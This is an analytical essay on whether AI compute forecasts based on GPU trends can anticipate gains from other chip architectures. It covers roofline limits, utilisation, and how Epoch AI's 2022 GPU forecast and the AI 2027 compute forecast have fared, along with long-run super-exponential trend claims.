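# Whether AI compute forecasts built on one type of chip can anticipate jumps from other chip architectures

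## How AI computing power is measured and forecast

Forecasts of AI computing power estimate how much arithmetic the world's AI chips will be able to do in a future year. Researchers use them to judge how soon more capable models could arrive, and the US government sets its chip export limits in closely related units. Forecasters usually extrapolate by plotting the performance of past chips against their release dates, fitting a trend and extending it. Most of the chips they plot are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives. GPUs were first built to draw images and turned out to suit AI.

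A single-paradigm forecast bases its trend only on chips of one architecture class, a group of chips that arrange arithmetic units, memory and the links between them in the same way and so share the same main limits. In *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Shafiq and Biewer (2026) doubt that such a forecast can anticipate jumps from other architectures, and they propose a separate model for each architecture. For example, fifteen years of GPU data might not help a forecaster predict that a new chip, which keeps its data in a different place, would run one part of the work perhaps ten times faster and another part no faster at all. Whether Shafiq and Biewer are right depends partly on what the forecaster counts as performance and which chips count as a different design.

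### What the chips do, and where they keep their data

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times. An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor can. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips as examples. These chips differ more in how they move numbers to the arithmetic units than in how quickly they multiply them.

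A GPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. At each step the chip copies some of the weights into small stores on the processor, feeds them to the arithmetic units and writes the results back. A TPU works in much the same way. *How to Think About TPUs* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how data moves from HBM into an on-chip store and then into a grid of multipliers, where each cell passes its partial sum to the next. The on-chip store feeds the grid about 22 times as fast as HBM could, but it is far too small to hold a large model. GPUs and TPUs differ more in how the chips are connected to each other. A TPU links directly to four or six neighbours, while GPUs within one group can all reach each other in a single hop.

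Some designers store the weights in on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of HBM. SRAM is fast, but GPUs and TPUs have only small amounts of it. Groq uses an ordinary-sized chip that it calls a language processing unit (LPU), while Cerebras uses a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. The figures below come from Patel and Singh's survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

| Chip | Where the weights sit | Capacity per chip | Memory bandwidth |
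|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (GPU) | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | HBM | 192 GB | 7.37 TB/s |
| Groq LPU, first version | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read or write data. On-chip memory has much higher bandwidth than off-chip memory but holds less data per chip. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that a model with 70 billion weights needs between 2 and 576 accelerators depending on the design, with Groq's needing the most. Spreading a model across that many chips adds traffic between them. Groq's chip was among the best in their calculation of speed against energy when they ignored this traffic, but not when they counted it. The newer Groq 3 has 0.5 GB of on-chip memory and about 150 TB/s of bandwidth, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative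 AI* (2026), so capacity is less of a problem than before but still limited.

### Peak performance and the roofline

The most common measure of a chip is its peak FLOP/s, the maximum number of floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) it could perform per second if it never had to wait for data. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s when working on 16-bit numbers.

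As a rough rule, halving the bits in each number doubles the operations per second, so a chip can look twice as fast on paper just from a change of number format. US export rules account for this with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened case-by-case review to certain exports to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM includes HBM but not memory built into the processor itself, so a chip that uses only built-in memory has zero DRAM bandwidth, however fast that memory is.

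Peak FLOP/s leaves out the waiting. The standard correction is the roofline model, which bounds what a given program can get from a given chip:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A chip can run a program only as fast as its arithmetic units calculate and its memory supplies data. Which of these limits applies depends on the program's operations per byte, meaning how much arithmetic it does with each byte it fetches. If this number is high, the chip runs at its peak arithmetic rate. If it is low, the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time, and adding more of them would not speed up the program. The crossover point is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, which is about 295 operations per byte for an H100.

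Language models can be limited by either arithmetic or memory bandwidth, depending on the phase. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. It uses each weight it fetches for many tokens (word fragments), so arithmetic is usually the limit. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights again for each token. For a single user, each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. Under the roofline model, an H100 can then reach at most about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. The first Groq chip has about a fifth of the H100's peak but needs only about two operations per byte to reach its own peak.

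GPU operators can reduce this problem by serving many users together, so that each weight fetched from memory is used in more calculations. *All About Rooflines*, by Austin and colleagues, shows that the operations per byte of a 16-bit matrix multiplication roughly equal the number of tokens in the batch, so a GPU needs close to 300 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much. However, the model also stores a record of each user's text, called the key-value cache, and must read it again for every new token. Users don't share these caches, so, as Patel and Singh point out, memory bandwidth limits this part of decode at any batch size.

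Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that a real workload achieves. Shafiq and Biewer put it at 35–50% for well-tuned work and as low as 10–20% for the rest. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. Utilisation also varies widely between operations on the same chip. On an H100, a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of peak, while one optimised routine for attention (the step that reads the key-value cache) reaches about 35%.

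### How a forecast is put together

A forecast of total computing power is a product of three terms:

useful computing power = peak performance per chip × number of chips × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the number of chips sold also grows about 1.6-fold a year, though the two rates cover different periods and the result is rough.

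A forecaster who starts from budgets can replace the first two terms with spending multiplied by price-performance, which is computing performance per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI finds that price-performance doubles about every two and a half years.

Measures of AI computing power often leave out utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can diverge from the specifications. The omission probably does little harm when comparing one GPU with the next, because utilisation is similar on both. The database also covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it excludes companies such as Cerebras.

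A new generation of GPU mainly raises the first term, peak performance, but a new architecture may change other terms. A chip with on-chip memory can have a lower peak than the GPU it replaces and still produce tokens faster, because its utilisation during decode is higher. A forecaster who tracks only peak performance would record no progress or a decline. A new architecture can also change the second term, chip supply. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. If HBM was the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would not have raised output, then a chip that needs no HBM might add to supply in a way that another GPU could not.

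The third term, utilisation, cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much it can contribute. A training run that obtains 40% of peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from higher utilisation, whatever the architecture. Single-user decode on an H100 obtains a third of one percent, so it can gain a factor of about 300. Higher utilisation could therefore produce large surprises in decode, especially with small batches, but there is little room for them in well-run training.

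### Jumps, slopes and units

On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line. One way growth can depart from that line is a jump in level, where the line shifts upwards and then continues at its old slope. A jump counts as a step-change if it equals several years of progress at the earlier rate. With growth of 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold jump equals nearly five years of progress.

Alternatively, the slope of the trend can change. If growth per chip rose from 1.6-fold to 2-fold a year, the difference would be only 25% after one year, which is easy to mistake for noise, but more than ninefold after ten years. A change in slope can therefore eventually have as large an effect as a jump, but forecasters have far longer to notice it. The slope can also change without a new architecture. For example, computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than the surge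 of 2023.

Growth estimates for the same chips can differ depending on the measure. Epoch AI reports that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models through long tasks of many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Joining the new series to the old one would show an acceleration caused by the change of measure.

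Jumps in measured chip performance often combine a real gain with a change of unit. In an older study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI estimated from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, the matrix-multiplying units that Nvidia added to its GPUs, runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Part of that increase comes from new circuits, and part comes from counting 16-bit operations, each of which is a smaller piece of work. Epoch AI also found that raw operations per second rose only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats supplying further gains. A forecaster who held the format fixed would have found a much slower trend in the same chips. Neither trend is exactly wrong, but developers did learn to train models on the shorter numbers, which is a good reason to count most of the gain as real.

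### Where one paradigm ends

There is no agreed definition of a different chip architecture, and sources disagree on whether TPUs count as one. Shafiq and Biewer call TPUs and Trainium close analogs of the GPU and describe only chips like Groq's and Cerebras's as new paradigms. Epoch AI likewise lists GPUs and TPUs together in its database of more than 180 accelerators. Patel and Singh instead classify GPUs as general-purpose processors and TPUs, along with Groq's LPU, as domain-specific ones. An Amazon guide, *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, also separates TPUs and Trainium from GPUs, though Amazon sells Trainium and has an interest in the distinction.

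If TPUs count as a separate paradigm from GPUs, a trend through Epoch AI's database already spans two architectures, and a defender of extrapolation can cite the TPU as a new design that an existing method incorporated. The defender loses that precedent if TPUs are grouped with GPUs, and most of the record then comes from one class of chip.

Grouping chips by their limits seems better for forecasting, and it puts the TPU with the GPU. Both depend on HBM, so both run short of bandwidth in decode, and an HBM shortage would affect both. They also perform similarly; *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* reports that in one setting of a SemiAnalysis test, Google's TPU v7 produced about 5% more tokens per chip than Nvidia's B200. The fact that the TPU could fit a trend is therefore weak evidence that a chip without HBM could fit it too.

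Even this boundary is blurred. Golden and colleagues describe every accelerator they tested as an arrangement of the same parts (compute cores, private and shared on-chip memory, and external memory), so the chips differ in the proportions of those parts. Vendors have also begun to sell different chips in combination. Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, now pairs its Rubin GPUs with racks of Groq 3 chips that help with decode, and Amazon uses Trainium for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* concludes that evaluators should now compare such pairs instead of single chips, and should include the link that carries the key-value cache from one pool of chips to the other.

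## The case for extrapolating from the dominant chip class

Buyers of AI chips spend nearly all their money on one architecture class, accelerators that depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a forecaster who understands that class understands most of the market. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on the accelerators in its database in the last quarter of 2025. Roughly 80% of that went to Nvidia's GPUs, and almost all the rest went to other chips in the same class, namely Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and accelerators from AMD and Huawei. The 80% somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. Nvidia's share of computing power is over 60%.

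A different kind of chip must account for a large share of AI chip spending before it can change total computing power much. Suppose a new design delivered ten times as much computing power per dollar and took 2% of spending. The computing power sold would rise by 18%, which is about two months of growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. At 10% of spending, it would rise by a factor of 1.9, or about eight months of growth. A buyer who spent a whole budget on the new chip would get the full tenfold increase, so this argument supports extrapolation much better for world totals than for a single company.

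Forecasters can also use the commitments that chip designers and their suppliers make years ahead. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would enter mass production in late 2026. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had recently started shipping them. Dean could also draw on published plans for the parts in shortest supply. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, had announced that it would expand its advanced packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, projected a similar rise in demand. Capital spending has also been fairly predictable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it has quadrupled at the largest cloud companies since the release of GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection.

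A simple trend is also hard to overfit. A straight line on a logarithmic scale has only a level and a slope to estimate, and there are hundreds of GPU data points to estimate them from. Groq and Cerebras have each released only a handful of chips, so a separate trend for either would rest on very little data. More complex curves can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. When Epoch AI added a logarithmic term to one GPU trend, the fit barely improved, and the extended curve predicted that future chips would perform worse than present ones.

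### A GPU forecast with a physical ceiling

That experiment comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study and about as careful as a single-paradigm forecast gets. The researchers collected 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Instead of fitting performance directly to time, they used a performance model, which relates a chip's speed to its features, and a feature model, which projects those features forward until they reach a physical limit:

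performance: P(t) = α × F(t) + ε(t)

features: F(t) = max(β × t, F_max) + u(t)

P(t) is the logarithm of peak FLOP/s at time t, F(t) stands for the chip's features, α and β are fitted coefficients, F_max is the physical limit, and ε and u are error terms. The "max" suits a quantity that shrinks, such as transistor size, which follows its trend down to the limit and then stays there. For a quantity that grows, such as the number of cores, the limit is a ceiling.

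The researchers started with 21 candidate features and ended with two: the number of cores (the units that do the arithmetic) and process size, a manufacturer's label in nanometres that closely tracks transistor size. They chose between models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises every extra variable. Cores and process size explained 95% of the variation in performance. Adding clock speed and three measures of memory raised that only to 96.8%, which did not justify the extra variables. The fitted equations are:

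log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

log₁₀(cores) = −221.65 + 0.1113 × year

log₁₀(process size) = 128.88 − 0.0633 × year

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives growth of 0.127 a year on the logarithmic scale. That is about 1.34-fold a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years, and four-fifths of it comes from extra cores. The model predicts speed from chip features very well, but it predicts core count, the feature that matters most, much less reliably. Time explains 88% of the variation in process size but only 41% of the variation in core count, partly because manufacturers release small and large GPUs in the same year.

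To set the ceiling, the researchers assumed that transistors could not shrink below roughly 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and might well stop sooner. After that, designers could still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors per core. No GPU in the data had fewer than about 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million, so the researchers placed a second limit around those values. They then ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates, fitting the trend to the best GPUs of each period. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and core counts stop rising in about 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

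The height of that plateau depends a good deal on the trend that leads up to it. For the median GPU, the researchers projected a plateau of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵, several times higher than for the best GPUs. The median can't plateau above the best, since both are subject to the same physics. The projection came out higher because the median GPU's performance had been doubling every 2.34 years, against 2.69 for the best. The researchers put more trust in the slower trend.

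The researchers acknowledged that their measure of performance excludes tensor cores, on which AI work mostly runs. They also acknowledged that the forecast has no explicit limit for heat and doesn't account for stacking circuits in three dimensions or for other paradigms, such as quantum or neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain). They argued that a replacement for the GPU would arrive slowly because the industry has already invested so much in research and specialised factories for the present technology. Transistor size would limit some of the alternatives too, though the researchers warned that they were not experts on those alternatives.

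### How the 2022 forecast has done

The forecast still looks reasonable in its own metric. Nvidia's specifications list about 67 trillion FLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for the H100 and roughly 80 trillion for the B200, so both are just below the low end of the predicted plateau. Nobody can check the plateau prediction until 2027 at the earliest.

The growth rate is harder to judge. 32-bit performance rose by about 20% from the H100 to the B200, released about two years apart, while the forecast trend for the best GPUs implies about 67%. But Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a January 2026 study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues that found a doubling time of 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, compared with 2.69 years in the forecast. The samples differ, since the 2022 data include GPUs of every kind, and a single generation is weak evidence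 of a trend. A likely reason for the recent slowdown is that Nvidia now gives more of each chip to tensor cores, leaving less for the circuits whose performance the forecast measures.

In the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use, chips have already passed the predicted plateau. The H100, which went on sale in the year of the forecast, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the top of the predicted range, and the B200 reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Growth has also been faster than forecast. The forecast trend for the best GPUs is 1.29-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate for AI chips is about 1.6-fold. Over five years, those rates give gains of 3.6-fold and 10.5-fold, a gap equal to about four years of progress on the slower trend.

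The researchers never claimed to predict tensor arithmetic, so it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. But Nvidia had been selling GPUs with tensor cores since 2017, so the most important change in AI hardware was already on the market when the researchers chose a metric that left it out. A reader who used the plateau to judge how much computing power AI would have in 2030 would have been badly wrong because of a change within GPUs, even without a new architecture class.

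### How the AI 2027 forecast works

Dean's forecast covers the world's whole stock of AI chips. It counts any chip that has a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's, and enough performance for its area, then converts the total to H100-equivalents. Dean expected the stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate is roughly the product of 1.35-fold annual growth in chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of chip area, and 1.65-fold annual growth in the total area of chips produced.

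Dean's efficiency rate extends a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected a Rubin GPU to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, six times as many as an H100, on about 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, splits the 2.5-fold annual growth of the leading systems evenly between more chips and better ones, which gives 1.6-fold growth per chip. Dean's rate is lower because he counts a larger chip as more production, while the paper counts it as a better chip.

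Dean based the production estimate on packaging and HBM, which limited output more than silicon wafers did. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced lines in 2023. Dean assumed that suppliers would double packaging and HBM capacity each year, but that harder manufacturing would reduce this growth by a factor of about 1.2, leaving 1.65x a year.

Dean adjusted the yearly totals for a different kind of chip only once. For 2027, Dean raised the efficiency of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, an increase of about 9%, mostly to allow for a wave of chips specialised for inference. To estimate how fast AI research assistants could run that year, Dean assumed specialised inference chips and calculated with memory bandwidth instead of TPP. So even this forecast doesn't rely on the GPU trend when the speed of a running model matters more than the total amount of arithmetic.

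### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

The table below compares Dean's figures with estimates based on Epoch AI's sales data. The first two years had already passed when Dean wrote, so only the figures from 2025 onwards are forecasts. Computing power is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of average new chip, Dean (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
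| Chip area produced, Dean (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power produced, Dean | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Computing power sold, from Epoch AI | 1.3 | 5.3 | about 13 | | |
| Stock at year end, Dean | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Cumulative sales at year end, from Epoch AI | 1.6 | 6.9 | about 20 | | |

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was only 10% below the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by then. But Dean was forecasting available computing power, and new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running then if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On those estimates, Dean's forecast was about 13% to 50% too high.

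Dean and Epoch AI also define an H100-equivalent differently. Dean uses TPP where Epoch AI uses 8-bit performance, though this rarely changes the result. Only Dean sets a minimum performance, which excludes some weaker chips that Epoch AI includes, such as Google's TPU v5e and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. These chips add up to less than a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales table, so the mismatch hardly affects the score. Epoch AI says conversions to H100-equivalents are most accurate for training.

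The close match at the end of 2025 was partly luck, because Dean's high starting point and low growth rate nearly cancelled out. Dean started from a stock of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's sales figures add up to 6.9 million. Some of that gap comes from older chips, since Epoch AI's series begins in 2022. Dean then projected that the stock would grow 2.1-fold during 2025, but it grew almost threefold.

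One year is too short to tell a good growth rate from a mediocre one. Epoch AI once estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Applying that rate to 6.9 million would have predicted 16 million for the end of 2025. The 3.3-fold rate that Epoch AI later fitted to sales since 2022 would have predicted 23 million. Both predictions are within about 20% of the estimate for that date.

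Data for 2026 suggest that the stock exceeds Dean's forecast. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's finding that the peak 8-bit performance of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That growth would raise the 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026, compared with about 27 million in Dean's forecast. The 33 million figure is rough because it combines older and newer data, and the number of chips actually running was lower. If sales continue at that pace, the total sold will be around 50 million at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's 40 million.

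Higher spending probably explains much of the difference. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and average computing power per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Together, those rates give 2.5-fold annual growth, which matches the recent growth in sales without any contribution from a new architecture.

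Dean came close on the amount of computing power but underestimated the electricity needed to run it by about a factor of two. The forecast has AI data centres needing 15 gigawatts in 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection, puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's data support the higher figure. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. The error could matter more in later years if electricity becomes the binding constraint.

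This record shows that extrapolation worked for a year or so while GPUs and similar chips dominated sales. It can't be used to judge how well the method works when a new architecture arrives, because Epoch AI's database leaves out Groq and Cerebras. If chips like theirs had already added a great deal of computing power, neither the forecast nor the data used to score it would include the gain.

### How far ahead the method can reach

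Even critics who want a separate forecast for each architecture concede that extrapolating from GPUs may hold until about 2028, which is roughly as far as product roadmaps reach. Companies have already designed most of the chips they will sell in 2027, and suppliers are already building the capacity to make them. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to cut production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, total output would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

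Over longer horizons, the choice of starting year makes a large difference. Epoch AI's estimate that sales have grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer estimate, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, falls outside that interval, mainly because the older fit includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Over five years, the newer rate multiplies sales by about 98 and the older rate by about 390. This fourfold difference comes entirely from which years of sales the forecaster fits, for the same chips. A forecaster would need to settle which years to use before worrying about a new architecture that might add a factor of two.

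People outside the field also use these extrapolations. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues extend Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times their figure for mid-2026. This projection runs a year past the point when Dean expected wafers to slow the trend.

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the AI 2027 group's projection of 435 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 but assumes somewhat slower growth, reaching about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Annual growth falls from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. As a check on the 370-gigawatt figure, the scenario estimates that there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could produce chips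 for 390 to 430 gigawatts if half their capacity went to AI.

The lithography check is new evidence, and it would apply to any chip that needs the same machines, whatever its architecture. But the growth path still comes largely from the AI 2027 group, including its then-unpublished work, so agreement between the two forecasts only weakly confirms either one. Measuring in gigawatts also hides the effect of a new design, because a chip that did three times as much useful work per watt would leave the 370-gigawatt figure unchanged.

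## The case for a long-run trend across successive technologies

A forecaster who wants to look further ahead than product roadmaps can fit the trend to computing as a whole instead of to GPUs. Since 1900, engineers have moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and, for AI, GPUs. A trend through all of these already includes the effects of past changes in technology. On this view, a chip that displaced the GPU would be the next change in the series, and progress would continue at roughly the long-run rate.

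### The long series

In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by how many millions of instructions per second $1,000 would buy. He reported a thousandfold gain over hand calculation by 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster growth after that. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same comparison for 49 famous machines in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001. Both series bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was super-exponential: the growth rate itself kept rising.

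In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus built a more careful series covering 253 devices. He measured each device's speed relative to a person calculating by hand and estimated what each unit of speed cost after inflation. By 2006, a dollar bought about seven trillion times as much computation as in 1850. The table converts his estimates into yearly growth in computing power per dollar.

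| Period | Main technologies | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays | 1.01-fold |
| 1945–55 | Valves | 1.57-fold |
| 1955–65 | Valves, transistors | 1.53-fold |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 1.44-fold |
| 1975–85 | Microprocessors | 1.24-fold |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 2.10-fold |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 1.84-fold |

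Growth was close to zero until a sharp break in about 1944, and then it varied a good deal from decade to decade. It slowed while transistors and then microprocessors were taking over, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and sped up again after 1985 with no change of basic technology. A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend from 1945 would have expected a gain of about 13% over the next twenty years, but the actual gain was about 6,000-fold.

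Moravec and Nordhaus disagree about how fast computing improved before World War II. Nordhaus puts the best pre-war machines at only 10 to 100 times the speed of a person, at most a tenth of Moravec's figure. Nordhaus warns that the early data are crude, with estimates for one machine differing by up to a factor of three, but that is too little to close the gap. The post-war surge looks like one stage of a steady acceleration if pre-war progress was fast, but like a single break that may never recur if it was slow.

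Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, examined six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected steady exponential growth in all six and could not reject super-exponential growth. But one upward break in the middle of a series would also make a single exponential fit badly, so the result is weak evidence that growth is still accelerating.

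*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that the cost of computing was still falling quickly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

### How S-curves could add up to an exponential

Defenders of the long trend explain its persistence with S-curves. In S-curve theory, a technology improves slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a limit. A common formula for this is:

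performance = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the year in which the technology is halfway to it, and r sets how steep the climb is.

Any one curve of this kind eventually flattens, but the combined total keeps growing if a new technology arrives every T years with a ceiling c times as high as the last. After T years, each technology has reached the point on its curve where its predecessor was, but c times higher, so the total has also risen c-fold. It therefore grows by an average factor of c^(1/T) a year. If each ceiling is 100 times the last, computing grows 58% a year when successors arrive every ten years and 36% when they arrive every fifteen. The theory doesn't specify c or T, and Kurzweil counted only four past successions from which to estimate them.

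Kurzweil offered a reason for progress to keep accelerating. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that people gain this knowledge in proportion to the computing power they use. With constant spending on computers, computing power per dollar then grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending, so computing power per dollar grows faster than exponentially.

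Recent experience doesn't fit well with the idea that the rate of improvement depends on spending. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, or roughly 49% growth a year. Average performance per dollar across all AI chips has risen at the same rate since 2023, even though quarterly spending on them rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. This is not a decisive test, because AI chips are only part of the spending that Kurzweil had in mind.

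*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) also found little support for the S-curve among 14 technologies in four markets (computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer). The technologies went through long plateaus broken by sharp, irregular improvements. Rival technologies crossed several times or never, whereas S-curve theory predicts that a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and finishes above it. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that a technology is finished, because it may still improve.

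AI chips have also improved in irregular steps, even within one architecture class. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over seven years, the first rate would give a 1.5-fold gain and the second a 128-fold gain. Progress could still average out to a steady rate over decades, but these irregular steps make a short stretch of data a bad guide to that rate.

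### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasts with doubling times of two to three years are too low because they capture only the GPU era, and that GPUs will level off like every technology before them. Extending an ordinary exponential from 2023 makes computing about 10 times cheaper by 2030. The post estimates that extending Kurzweil's super-exponential curve makes it closer to 1,000 times cheaper.

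The thousandfold figure looks too high even on the post's own assumptions. The author calculated a current doubling time of 0.93 years, which gives a gain of around 200-fold in seven years. Kurzweil's published formula gives about 260-fold. In the comments, the author called the estimate approximate and guessed at a gain of at least a hundredfold.

An older forecast based on the long-run record was much more modest. According to the research group AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements.

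| | Growth per year | Gain, early 2023 to late 2025 | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, exponential | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's trend | 1.5-fold | 3.1-fold | 18-fold |
| Kurzweil's formula | 2.1-fold, rising | 8-fold | 260-fold |
| LessWrong post, super-exponential | 2.7-fold | 15-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 1.5-fold | 2.5 to 3-fold | 16-fold if continued |

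The lower measured gain compares the first and last quarters, and the higher one follows the fitted trend. By either measure, the ordinary exponentials were close and the super-exponentials were far too high. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, would give a gain of between 9-fold and 35-fold over seven years. Performance per dollar would now have to quadruple every year until early 2030 to reach a 1,000-fold gain on schedule.

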